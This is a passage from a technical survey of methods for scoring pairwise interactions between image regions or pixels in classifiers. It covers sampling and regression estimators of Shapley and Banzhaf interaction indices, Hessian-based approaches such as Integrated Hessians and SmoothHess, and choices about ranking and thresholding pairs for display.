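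They also consider a majority vote among three inputs. If the third input is off, the other two must both be on to form a majority, which gives a difference of 1. If the third is on, either of the other two is enough, and the difference is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these differences to zero, so an image classifier that needs any two of three parts would appear to have no pairwise interactions.

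Tsai and colleagues reply with a game in which the Shapley-Taylor index does badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and friction between each pair subtracts 0.1. The difference for a further pair is −0.1 in any team that already has at least two members. With nobody present it is 1.9, because the two newcomers make the task possible. With one person present it is −1.1, because either newcomer would have been enough. Averaging these differences gives 0.1 under Shapley-Taylor, 0 under the Shapley interaction index, −0.09 under Faith-Shap and −0.11 under Banzhaf.

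Tsai and colleagues regard the negative scores as correct because most teams experience friction. That is a judgement about which contexts matter, and we can't use efficiency to make it, since both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are efficient. For images, another reason to give small contexts less weight is that the classifier may be responding to the mask. This risk affects dividends most and Shapley-Taylor scores to a lesser extent.

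### Sampling contexts

An exact calculation of the averaged indices needs up to $2^n$ masked images. *shapiq* (2024) describes an open-source library for computing interaction indices. Its benchmark has precomputed values only for games with up to 16 players, the equivalent of a 4-by-4 grid of patches. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would need about a minute for the 65,536 masked images of such a grid, but more than 35,000 years for 50 superpixels. For most images, then, analysts can only estimate the index and cannot check the estimate against the exact value.

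The most direct estimator draws random contexts for a pair and averages the differences. The average approaches the Shapley interaction index if every context size is equally likely, and the Banzhaf index if each other region is included with probability 1/2. Each difference requires four masked images, so using 100 contexts for each of the 1,225 pairs of 50 superpixels requires 490,000 masked images.

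MultiSHAP uses this approach for models that process an image together with a text. It divides the image into 49 patches and scores pairs of one patch and one word. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, an explanation took 17.5 seconds with 32 random contexts and 70 seconds with 128. Wang and Wang state that 32 to 128 contexts give stable estimates. They repeated their experiments with three random seeds, but they averaged summaries over 500 examples per dataset, which can be stable even if the scores of individual pairs are not.

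According to the pseudocode, MultiSHAP draws each context uniformly from all subsets and uses it only for pairs with neither member in the context. About a quarter of contexts omit both members of a given pair, so the pair gets about 32 differences from 128 contexts and about eight from 32. A plain average of these differences estimates the Banzhaf interaction index, not the Shapley interaction index that the paper defines. The paper's text also mentions stratifying the draws by context size, which would change the weights again.

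Permutation sampling puts all regions in a random order and reveals them one at a time. For the Shapley interaction index, each order gives a difference only for pairs of regions that are consecutive in that order. With 50 superpixels, an order covers 49 of the 1,225 pairs and requires about 100 masked images. Giving each pair 100 differences on average would take 2,500 orders and about 245,000 masked images, which is still a lot but half as many as the direct method needs.

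Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, found a way to use every masked image for every pair. They rewrite the index as a weighted sum over values instead of differences:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} w\big(|T|,\,|T \cap \{i,j\}|\big)\, v(T),$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of regions. The weight $w$ depends only on how many regions the masked image shows and how many of the two tested regions are among them. It is positive if the image shows both regions or neither, and negative if it shows exactly one. In the three-region game, the masked image with A and B has a value of 6. It enters the Shapley interaction score of AB with a weight of ½, and the scores of AC and BC with a weight of −½. One run of the classifier therefore updates all three scores.

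SHAP-IQ calculates the contribution of the smallest and largest sets exactly, if there are few enough of them, and samples the rest. Its estimates are right on average. The probability that a score is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(K\epsilon^2)$, where $K$ is the number of sampled masked images and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single weighted value. To halve $\epsilon$ with the same guarantee, the analyst needs four times as many images. The analyst can also estimate the variance from the sample and attach an error bar to each pair's score. However, $\sigma^2$ can be large because each sampled term contains the whole output, rather than a difference in which most of the output cancels.

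*SVARM-IQ* (2024) reduces this problem by sorting the masked images into groups before averaging. All images in a group show the same number of regions and the same members of the tested pair. Each index is a weighted combination of the group averages, so the same masked images can provide estimates of several indices without running the classifier again. An analyst can then check whether the top pairs depend on the index.

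### Fitting a regression

Pair scores can also come from a regression. The analyst collects random masked images and fits

$$v(T) \approx \sum_{i \in T} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq T} e_{ij},$$

where $e_i$ is a coefficient for each region and $e_{ij}$ one for each pair. Fitting an additive version, without the pair terms, gives Shapley values if the regression weights masked images by size in the right way. KernelSHAP, a popular method for attribution maps, relies on this. With pair terms and the same weights, the coefficients are the Faith-Shap scores.

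It was unclear for a long time whether a regression could also produce the Shapley interaction index. Fumagalli and colleagues proved in 2024 that it can for pairs, and support their conjecture for larger groups with numerical tests. Their method first fits the additive part and then finds the pair scores that best explain what is left. Writing $\phi_i$ for the Shapley values and $\phi_{ij}$ for the Shapley interaction scores, the combined approximation is

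$$\hat v(T) = \sum_{i \in T} \phi_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{one of } i,j \text{ in } T} \phi_{ij},$$

where the second sum covers the pairs that the mask splits. In the three-region game, the masked image with only A splits AB and AC, so the approximation is $3.75 - \tfrac12(3.5 - 1) = 2.5$. The true value is 3.

In this game, the approximation is off by exactly 0.5 for all six partly masked images, too low when one region is visible and too high when two are. More samples would not help, since the regression already has all the values. The errors come from the three-way dividend of 3, which no combination of single and pair terms can reproduce. An analyst can tell from large errors in such a fit that the pair scores contain parts of larger interactions.

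The number of coefficients limits how many regions regression can handle, because the fit needs at least one masked image per coefficient and preferably many more. That is at least 1,275 images for 50 superpixels and over 19,000 for a 14-by-14 grid. Fumagalli and colleagues report that their regression method, which is included in the shapiq library, outperformed sampling methods on a range of datasets and models.

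### Assuming that few interactions matter

If only a few interactions are large, an analyst can find them without estimating thousands of coefficients. *SPEX* (2025) applies this idea to language models by using a Fourier transform for on-off inputs. The Fourier coefficient of a pair is the average value over all masked inputs, with a minus sign for inputs that show exactly one of the two. Multiplying it by four gives the Banzhaf interaction index. For the pair AB in the three-region game, this is

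$$4 \cdot \frac{0 - 3 - 1 + 3 + 6 - 3.5 - 4 + 9.5}{8} = 3.5.$$

When almost all Fourier coefficients are close to zero, SPEX can find the large ones using a specially designed set of masks. It uses Fourier coefficients rather than dividends because small errors in the output stay small in the coefficients but can grow in the dividends. The dividend of a group of ten regions, for instance, adds and subtracts 1,024 values.

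*ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX works with about 1,000 input features, and that its own method gives equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many model calls. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the language model's output on masked inputs, then computes the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which takes no further calls to the language model. The method works best when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when several features interact, some smaller groups of those features also interact. It is weaker when a few isolated interactions matter.

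Whether these savings carry over to images depends on how the image is divided into regions. A patch grid can split an object into several pieces, and the extra interactions between them may violate the assumption that few interactions matter, even for a simple classifier. Superpixels that follow the object's outline would fit this assumption better.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) also replaces the model with an imitation, in this case a tensor network, which compactly stores a function with a separate term for every combination of inputs. The method computes Shapley values and interactions exactly for the imitation, using only $4(n-1)$ evaluations of it per pair. On tabular data, this was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy, and a single trained imitation can serve a group of nearby inputs. Errors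 in the imitation carry over to the scores, and pair scores are more sensitive to them. If the imitation is off by at most $\epsilon$ on every masked input, a Shapley value is off by at most $2\epsilon$ and a pair score by at most $4\epsilon$.

### Noise in a four-term difference

A pairwise difference combines four values, while the effect of a single region combines two. If each value has an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the error variance is $4\sigma^2$ for the pairwise difference and $2\sigma^2$ for the single-region effect. To make the two equally precise, the analyst would need twice as many samples per value for the pairwise difference, which also has twice as many values, so it would need four times as many samples in total. The interaction is also often smaller than the effects that cancel out of it, so the same error is larger relative to the interaction. Among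 thousands of noisy pairs, some will rank highly by chance.

With a fixed baseline, such as black, the classifier always gives the same output for the same masked image, so the only noise in the score comes from sampling the contexts. A baseline that samples its fills also adds noise to each of the four values in the difference.

Aghilar and colleagues reduce this noise by using the same sampled fills for all four masked images, a technique they call diamond sampling. Take the dog's ear and muzzle from the first example, with values of 1.0 and 1.5 alone and 4.0 together. If a bright fill happens to raise the logit by 0.6 in all four images, the difference is

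$$4.6 - 1.6 - 2.1 + 0.6 = 1.5,$$

exactly as it would be without the disturbance. If each image gets its own fill, the disturbances might instead be 0.6, −0.4, −0.5 and 0.3. The difference is then $4.6 - 0.6 - 1.0 + 0.3 = 3.3$, more than twice the correct score.

Shared fills don't always help. Let $a$ be the output with both regions, $b$ and $c$ the outputs with only one of them, and $d$ the output with neither. Diamond sampling has a lower variance than independent sampling with the same number of model calls if

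$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) + \mathrm{Cov}(a,c) + \mathrm{Cov}(b,d) + \mathrm{Cov}(c,d) > \mathrm{Cov}(a,d) + \mathrm{Cov}(b,c).$$

The covariances on the left are between masked images that differ by one region, and those on the right are between images that differ by two. The condition is plausible for many classifiers, since a fill should have more similar effects on more similar images. Suppose all four outputs have a variance of 1, with covariances of 0.8 on the left and 0.7 on the right. The variance of the difference then falls from 4 to $4 - 2(3.2) + 2(1.4) = 0.4$.

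With covariances of 0.1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, it rises to 5.2. This can happen when revealing one region reverses a fill's effect on the classifier's output and revealing the other reverses it again.

The theorem compares diamond sampling with an estimator that draws a separate context and a separate fill for each of the four terms. Estimators that average pairwise differences already use the same context for all four, so they would gain less than the theorem suggests. Aghilar and colleagues checked the condition on synthetic models. For an image classifier, an analyst can estimate the six covariances from a small number of shared fills before deciding whether to use diamond sampling. The paper measures prediction loss instead of a logit, so it reverses all four signs to make a positive difference mean synergy. Reversing the signs does not affect the variance.

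### Weighted Banzhaf scores for image patches and words

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies regression to grids of 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 patches. Its method, FIxLIP, explains models such as CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and the model's output is the similarity between the two lists. FIxLIP treats both patches and words as players and scores pairs within the image, within the text and across the two.

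The Banzhaf index keeps each region with probability one half, while FIxLIP uses an adjustable probability $p$. A high $p$ leaves most of the image visible, so the masked images look more like the training data. In the three-region game, the context is empty with probability $1-p$, so each pair's score is its dividend plus $3p$. The table shows how the scores change with $p$.

| Pair | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.7$ |
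|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| AC | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| BC | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

AC ranks second at $p = 0.3$ and last at the two higher values of $p$, and its score becomes positive above $p = 0.83$. Therefore, $p$ is part of the definition of the score, not just a detail of how it is estimated.

Baniecki and colleagues observed a related effect when they removed patches and words from 1,000 image-caption pairs. Explanations with $p = 0.7$ were more faithful when less than half of the input was missing, and those with $p = 0.3$ were more faithful when more was missing.

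FIxLIP saves time by masking images and captions separately. With 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions, for example, the two networks run 3,072 times in total, and pairing every image with every caption gives $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million) similarity values. Baniecki and colleagues used $2^{21}$ values for weighted Banzhaf scores and $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) for Shapley interactions. The two computations took a similar amount of time. They measured a speed-up of more than 20 times for running the model and about 5 times for the whole explanation.

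The combined values are not independent, because each masked image appears in many of them. The paper proves bounds on how much this dependence affects the error that the regression minimises. In the example, the 2.1 million values are equivalent to between 683 and 2.1 million independent ones.

The larger budget did not improve results in a test with known objects. Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and measured what share of the total interaction between words and patches had the correct sign. The correct sign is positive for patches that show the named object and negative for the others. With four named objects, the share was 0.81 to 0.85 for weighted Banzhaf scores, depending on $p$, 0.86 for Shapley interactions, and only 0.37 for Shapley values, which have no pair terms. The test shows the benefit of scoring pairs of words and patches, but it does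 not include pairs of patches.

An ordinary image classifier has no second network whose inputs the analyst could combine with the masked images, so each value requires a full run, which removes the time saving. Adjusting $p$ still works just as well.

Larger grids remain difficult even for FIxLIP. A 14-by-14 grid with 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs. By default, the method keeps the 72 players with the largest individual scores and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. A region whose positive and negative interactions cancel can have a small individual score, so this filter may remove it and all its pairs. Baniecki and colleagues also found that the explanations became less faithful as the number of patches grew.

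## Computing pixel interactions from second derivatives

All the scores so far compare masked images, so the analyst has to choose a baseline and run the classifier many times. An analyst with access to the network's internals can instead compute its second derivatives, which give interactions between single pixels without masking the image.

The Hessian is the matrix of an output's second derivatives with respect to every pair of input values. Its entry for values $i$ and $j$ is

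$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x + he_i + he_j) - f(x + he_i) - f(x + he_j) + f(x)}{h^2},$$

where $x$ is the photograph as a list of pixel values, and $he_i$ raises value $i$ alone by $h$. The numerator has the same four terms as the pairwise difference, but each value is either slightly brighter or unchanged, instead of present or removed. All other pixels keep their original content. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so a pair of pixels has nine entries, which the analyst can add up.

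For the constructed classifier with the logit $2a + 2b + 10ab$, the second-derivative entry for the two regions is 10 at any brightness. This means that brightening one region makes the logit respond more strongly to brightening the other. The entry doesn't measure whether the content of the two regions jointly supports the class, because that depends on what we compare the content with. Removing the regions gave a score of 1.6 with a black baseline and −0.9 with a grey one.

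For a smooth function, the two measures are related. If the other pixels stay as they are and $x'$ is the baseline, the pairwise difference for removing $i$ and $j$ is

$$\int_{x'_i}^{x_i}\int_{x'_j}^{x_j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds.$$

Removal therefore adds up the Hessian entry for two pixels over all combinations of their brightness values between the baseline and the photograph. These combinations form a rectangle, and the Hessian computed at the photograph gives the entry's value at only one corner.

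The Hessian at a single point can miss an interaction. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a network with two on-off inputs whose output is high when exactly one is on. The output is flat near all four combinations, so the Hessian is zero at each of them. But if the high output is 1 and the low output is 0, the pairwise difference with both inputs on is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$.

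### Why the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero

Many image classifiers consist of ReLU units. The smallest example with two inputs is the function from the first section,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The slope in each input is 1 where the sum is positive and 0 where it is negative. The slopes change only at the crease, where the sum is zero, so the second derivative is zero everywhere else. Yet the function's pairwise difference was 2 for inputs of 1 and a baseline of −1, because the whole interaction comes from the crease, which the Hessian does not capture.

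A deep ReLU network is also piecewise linear, with many more pieces. The Hessian of any logit is therefore zero at almost every image, even when regions interact strongly.

### CASO: taking the curvature from the loss

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, avoid this problem by differentiating the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For classifiers, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. Even if the logits are piecewise linear, the conversion to probabilities is curved, so the loss has a nonzero Hessian:

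$$H = W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W^{\top}.$$

Here $p$ lists the class probabilities, and each column of $W$ is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the input. The entry for two input values is the covariance, across classes weighted by their probabilities, between the logits' slopes with respect to those two values.

All of this curvature comes from the final conversion of logits to loss, so the loss can have interactions that the logits don't have. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits $x_1 + x_2$ and 0. Both logits are additive, but the loss's Hessian entry for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. This entry is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$.

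CASO, short for context-aware second-order, uses this Hessian to find the change $\Delta$ to the image that maximises

$$\nabla \ell^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta - \lambda_1\|\Delta\|_1 - \lambda_2\|\Delta\|_2^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The first two terms predict how much the change raises the loss. The $\lambda_1$ penalty sets small changes to exactly zero, and the $\lambda_2$ penalty limits the overall size. Singla and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to more than half the largest eigenvalue of $H$, because otherwise the curvature term could reward ever larger changes. The importance of each input value is the size of its change. CASO therefore produces an ordinary heat map that takes interactions into account, but no scores for pairs.

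The curvature often makes little difference to the map. Singla and colleagues prove that, without the $\lambda_1$ penalty, CASO gives nearly the same map as CAFO, the version without the Hessian, when there are many classes and the predicted one has a probability close to 1. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the two maps were similar when a ResNet-50 was confident and differed when it wasn't. Mehrotra and colleagues later compared the two methods on four networks and two datasets by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy. The average scores were equal to two decimal places in all eight cases.

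### Integrated Hessians

To find interactions in a logit, the analyst has to smooth the network. Janizek and colleagues replace every ReLU unit in the trained network with SoftPlus, which has a rounded corner:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the unit close to ReLU, and a small $\beta$ rounds it more. The network needs no retraining.

Their method, Integrated Hessians, extends an attribution method called Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the photograph $x$ and averages the slopes along the way:

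$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attribution $\phi_i$ is itself a function of the image. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to measure how much pixel $j$ contributes to the importance of pixel $i$. For two different pixels, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\gamma\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\gamma(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\gamma.$$

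Substituting $u = \alpha\gamma$ shows that the Hessian entry at a fraction $u$ of the way from the baseline to the photograph has a weight of $-u\ln u$, which is zero at both ends and highest at $u = 1/e$, about 37% of the way. With a black baseline, the score therefore depends mainly on darkened versions of the photograph, and the curvature at the photograph itself has no weight.

The method detects the interaction in the example with two on-off inputs because the path crosses the curved part of the function. The scores are also complete, meaning that the sum of $\Gamma_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$, including each pixel with itself, equals $f(x) - f(x')$. After the SoftPlus replacement, $f$ is the smoothed network, so this total can differ slightly from the original classifier's change in output between $x'$ and $x$.

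In the constructed classifier with a black baseline, the pair gets 0.4 in each of its two cells, the first region gets 0.8 with itself, and the second gets 2.0 with itself. The four cells add up to the logit of 3.6. The pairwise difference was 1.6, so the pair's cells contain only half of it. Janizek and colleagues interpret a region's score with itself as its main effect after subtracting interactions, but here that score still includes a quarter of the interaction. The first region's score with itself is 0.8, although that region alone raised the logit by only 0.4.

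Integrated Hessians also depends on the baseline. Changing the baseline from black to mid-grey changes each of the pair's cells from 0.4 to −0.225. When a single baseline is hard to justify, Janizek and colleagues average over several training images used as baselines.

### SmoothHess

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the output of the whole network instead of its individual units. The smoothed output is the average over noisy copies of the photograph:

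$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \delta)\big],$$

where $\delta$ adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input value. This average has no creases, and SmoothHess is its Hessian.

Averaging the Hessians of the noisy copies would not work, because they are all zero. Torop and colleagues instead extend Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, to show that gradients are enough:

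$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x+\delta)}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

The analyst adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient at the noisy image, and multiplies the noise added to value $i$ by the gradient entry for value $j$. Averaging this product over many draws and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the estimate. It is positive if brightening $i$ tends to increase the gradient entry for $j$. With finitely many draws, the estimates for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ differ slightly, so the method averages them.

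For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1 and $\sigma = 1$, about 8% of the noisy copies have $x_1 + x_2 < 0$. The SmoothHess interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is about 0.10, whereas the ordinary Hessian interaction is zero.

A small $\sigma$ makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the slope for $j$ is a constant $g$, so the correct entry is zero. Each draw still contributes $\delta_i g/\sigma^2$, which has standard deviation $|g|/\sigma$. Using every noise pattern twice, once with its sign reversed, cancels these contributions exactly. Torop and colleagues report that this mirrored noise can make the estimate converge faster.

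### Predicting the output nearby

A gradient and a Hessian together give a second-order approximation of the output near the photograph:

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x) + G^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta.$$

Torop and colleagues tested SmoothHess by comparing this prediction with the network's actual output at random points within a given distance of the photograph. For $G$ they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They used fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (a similar dataset of clothing pictures) and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the mean squared error for the logit of the predicted class on 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

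| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothHess with SmoothGrad | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus Hessian and gradient | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Gradient of the original network | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

At the smallest radius, the typical error was about 0.03 logit units for SmoothHess, 0.05 for SoftPlus and 0.11 for SmoothGrad alone. SmoothHess had the lowest error for all 18 combinations of dataset, radius and output, even though the authors tried only three values of $\sigma$ for it and over a hundred values of $\beta$ for SoftPlus. At radius 0.25, its advantage over SoftPlus for the class logit was smaller on the simpler datasets, where its error was about a fifth lower on MNIST and a third lower on FashionMNIST.

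The CIFAR-10 errors vary a lot between images, with standard deviations at radius 0.25 of 0.0047 for SmoothHess and 0.0065 for SoftPlus, several times the averages. With 100 images, the standard errors are about 0.0005 and 0.0007, and the gap between the two methods is 0.0011, so it could depend on a few images. The advantage of both methods over SmoothGrad alone is larger and also appears on the other datasets, so including curvature seems to improve the prediction.

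The test covers only small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.25 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about one brightness step out of 255. Turning a single mid-grey pixel black is a change of size 0.87. A low error at radius 0.25 is therefore little evidence that the prediction holds when regions are removed. It also doesn't validate each pair's score, because the prediction adds up millions of entries whose errors can cancel.

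Torop and colleagues also used the approximation to find small changes that make the network predict another class. With changes of size 0.2, 38.5% of the CIFAR-10 images kept their predicted class under SmoothHess, compared with 42.0% under both SoftPlus and SmoothGrad alone. At size 1.0, SmoothGrad alone changed every prediction, while 4.5% of images kept their class under SmoothHess. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour over such a large area may be too complex for the curvature term to help.

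### What the image figures show

The paper's image figures show interactions for three CIFAR-10 test images, of a car, a frog and a dog. Torop and colleagues divided each image into 20 to 25 SLIC superpixels and summed the Hessian entries between each pair of superpixels. A heat map for each image shows how one chosen superpixel interacts with all the others.

In each image, the chosen superpixel has a strong positive interaction with a nearby one on the same object. The car's side mirror interacts with its front wheel, the tip of the frog's head with the side of the head, and the upper part of the dog's front leg with the lower part. The dog's leg resembles the muzzle in the earlier example, where the interaction arose because a border split one part of the object. We can't tell from the figures whether the mirror and wheel interact for the same reason.

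Each sum is exactly the second derivative of the output when all values in one superpixel brighten equally and all values in the other do too. Larger superpixels contribute more entries, which alone can make their sums larger. Torop and colleagues call the visual comparison subjective. It covers one chosen superpixel in each of three images, so it also can't show whether a map of the top pairs across the whole image would be scattered.

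### How the smoothing level changes the scores

The smoothing level decides which creases affect the score. Consider an invented function with two separate interactions,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_4),$$

for an image where $x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3 + x_4 = 2$. The first crease is closer, but the second is three times as sharp. SmoothHess gives these scores:

| Pair | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
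|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The highest-scoring pair changes between $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 1$. The scores are exact, so more noisy copies would not settle which pair should come first. An analyst must choose how large a neighbourhood of the photograph the explanation should cover. In an image with $d$ input values, most noise patterns have a total size close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so to choose $\sigma$, Torop and colleagues suggest dividing the desired radius by $\sqrt{d}$.

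SmoothHess changed sign in a small trained network with two inputs. The training data had an interaction of 1 between the inputs within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. At the origin, SmoothHess was close to 1 at low smoothing levels and fell towards −5 as $\sigma^2$ rose from about 0.1 to 1. The SoftPlus Hessian didn't follow this pattern at any clear setting of $\beta$.

In another small network, the interaction strengths in the four quadrants around the origin were 5, 3, 12 and −10, with an average of 2.5. SmoothHess stayed near 2.5 except at very low smoothing levels, where it picked up local noise. The SoftPlus score matched the average only over a narrow range of $\beta$. Torop and colleagues attribute this to SoftPlus smoothing each unit inside the network, which doesn't guarantee that points equally far from the image get equal weight.

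Mehrotra and colleagues remark, from their experience with image classifiers, that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in H-Sets, their method for merging interacting pixels into groups. They support this with a plot of the activation functions' derivatives, but they don't measure noise in the resulting maps and so don't establish how much SoftPlus adds.

They replace SoftPlus with a function whose slope is $1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau}$ for negative $z$ and $z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau}$ otherwise, with $\tau = 0.001$ in the plot. According to this formula, the slope rises from 0 to 1 below zero, drops back to 0 at zero and rises to 1 again. The second derivative leaves out the drop, so it integrates to 2, whereas the slope of ReLU rises by only 1. The formula alone doesn't make the replacement smoother, so showing that it improves the maps would require a direct comparison.

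### Memory and time at ImageNet size

A full Hessian has one entry for each combination of two input values. The table assumes 4 bytes per entry.

| Dataset | Input values | Hessian entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.6 million | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |

The matrix is symmetric, so storing each pair once halves the memory to 45 GB, but that is still a lot for one explanation. Torop and colleagues name this quadratic growth as a limitation and suggest estimating only the leading eigenvectors. The number of noisy copies required by SmoothHess's error bound also grows, roughly in proportion to the number of input values, so an ImageNet image would need about 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image if the other constants stayed the same.

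Singla and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by working with its decomposition, which took about 4.2 seconds for a ResNet-50 on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Mehrotra and colleagues later timed CASO at 2 to 16 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, and H-Sets at 16 to 46 seconds. Neither method produces a complete set of pair scores, because CASO returns one number per input value and H-Sets computes only the Hessian rows it needs to build its groups.

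Janizek and colleagues timed the computation of all pairwise interactions for up to 500 inputs. With few inputs, Integrated Hessians was slower than other methods, but it became more practical as the number of inputs grew. For 1,000 samples with 500 inputs each, they estimated that a sampled Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. An ImageNet image has about 300 times as many input values as one of these samples, and about 90,000 times as many pairs.

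Analysts who only need scores between superpixels can avoid computing the full matrix. Multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, and software can do it without building the matrix. If the vector has ones for the values in one superpixel and zeros elsewhere, the product gives the sum of that superpixel's interactions with each input value. Adding these sums within each superpixel gives one row of the table of pairs. With 50 superpixels, 50 such products on a SoftPlus network cover all 1,225 pairs, compared with 1,276 masked images for scores in the empty context. Integrated Hessians would repeat the products at each point along its path. For SmoothHess, the analyst can add up the noise and the slopes within each superpixel before multiplying them, which keeps memory use manageable by reducing the stored matrix to 50 by 50. The analyst still needs enough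 noisy copies for a reliable estimate.

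## Ranking the pairs and drawing the top few

An analyst who has scored all 1,225 pairs of 50 superpixels still has to decide how to rank the pairs, how many to keep, and how to draw them. Each decision can change the picture even if the scores stay the same.

### Signed scores, magnitudes and squares

Ranking by signed score puts reinforcing pairs at the top and redundant pairs at the bottom. In the three-region game, the signed order of the Harsanyi dividends is AB (2), BC (0), AC (−2.5). A map of the top two would include BC, which has no dividend, and leave out AC, which has the largest in magnitude. An analyst can avoid this by drawing pairs from both ends of the list, as Blücher and colleagues did for their bird photographs. PredDiff's raw effect has the opposite sign, negative for regions that reinforce each other, so drawing its highest scores would show the redundant pairs.

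Ranking pairs by magnitude gives strong redundancy the same chance of appearing as strong reinforcement, so the map needs colours or line styles to distinguish their signs. Squaring each pair's final score gives the same ranking.

It does matter whether the analyst squares before or after averaging over contexts. If a pair's differences have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ across contexts, then

$$\text{average of the squares} = m^2 + s^2.$$

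In the majority vote among three inputs, each pair's difference is 1 or −1, depending on the third input. These differences average to 0, but their squares average to 1. Squaring before averaging therefore keeps pairs whose sign depends on the context, but the result no longer shows whether the two members of a pair reinforce each other, duplicate each other or do both.

Squaring also turns noise into apparent interaction. If each difference has a random error with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the squared difference is too high by $\tau^2$ on average. Pairs with noisier estimates therefore move up the list. This can happen when the fills are sampled, but not when the baseline and contexts are fixed.

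### Where to cut off the list

Drawing the top $k$ pairs gives every map the same number of pairs, even if the image has hardly any interactions. A threshold lets the number vary, but the map may be empty or contain thousands of pairs. A threshold of 0.5 logits tends to include more pairs from a classifier with larger logits. A threshold of half the highest score adjusts to the classifier, but always includes at least one pair, however weak.

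A NeurIPS reviewer of the Archipelago paper by Tsang and colleagues wrote that the threshold "seems critical to any user-facing visualization", since realistic models probably have nonzero interactions for all pairs. The meta-reviewer asked Tsang and colleagues to discuss how to choose the threshold. The published paper notes that a visualization may need an initial threshold on the ranking to keep the explanation simple, and leaves the threshold's value to the analyst.

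A top-$k$ map mainly hides how much of the total interaction lies outside it. In an invented example, five of the 1,225 pairs have a magnitude of 1.0 and the other 1,220 have a magnitude of 0.05 each. The five stand out, but their share of the total depends on how the analyst adds up the scores.

| Measure | Total over all pairs | Share of the top five | Pairs needed for half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
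| Magnitude | 66 | 8% | 565 |
| Square | 8.05 | 62% | 5 |

A caption could truthfully give either 8% or 62% for the same map, depending on whether the figure is calculated from squared scores or magnitudes. Squaring gives the few large scores more weight relative to the many small ones. Adding up signed scores would be less useful, because positive and negative interactions could cancel and make the contribution of the undrawn pairs look small.

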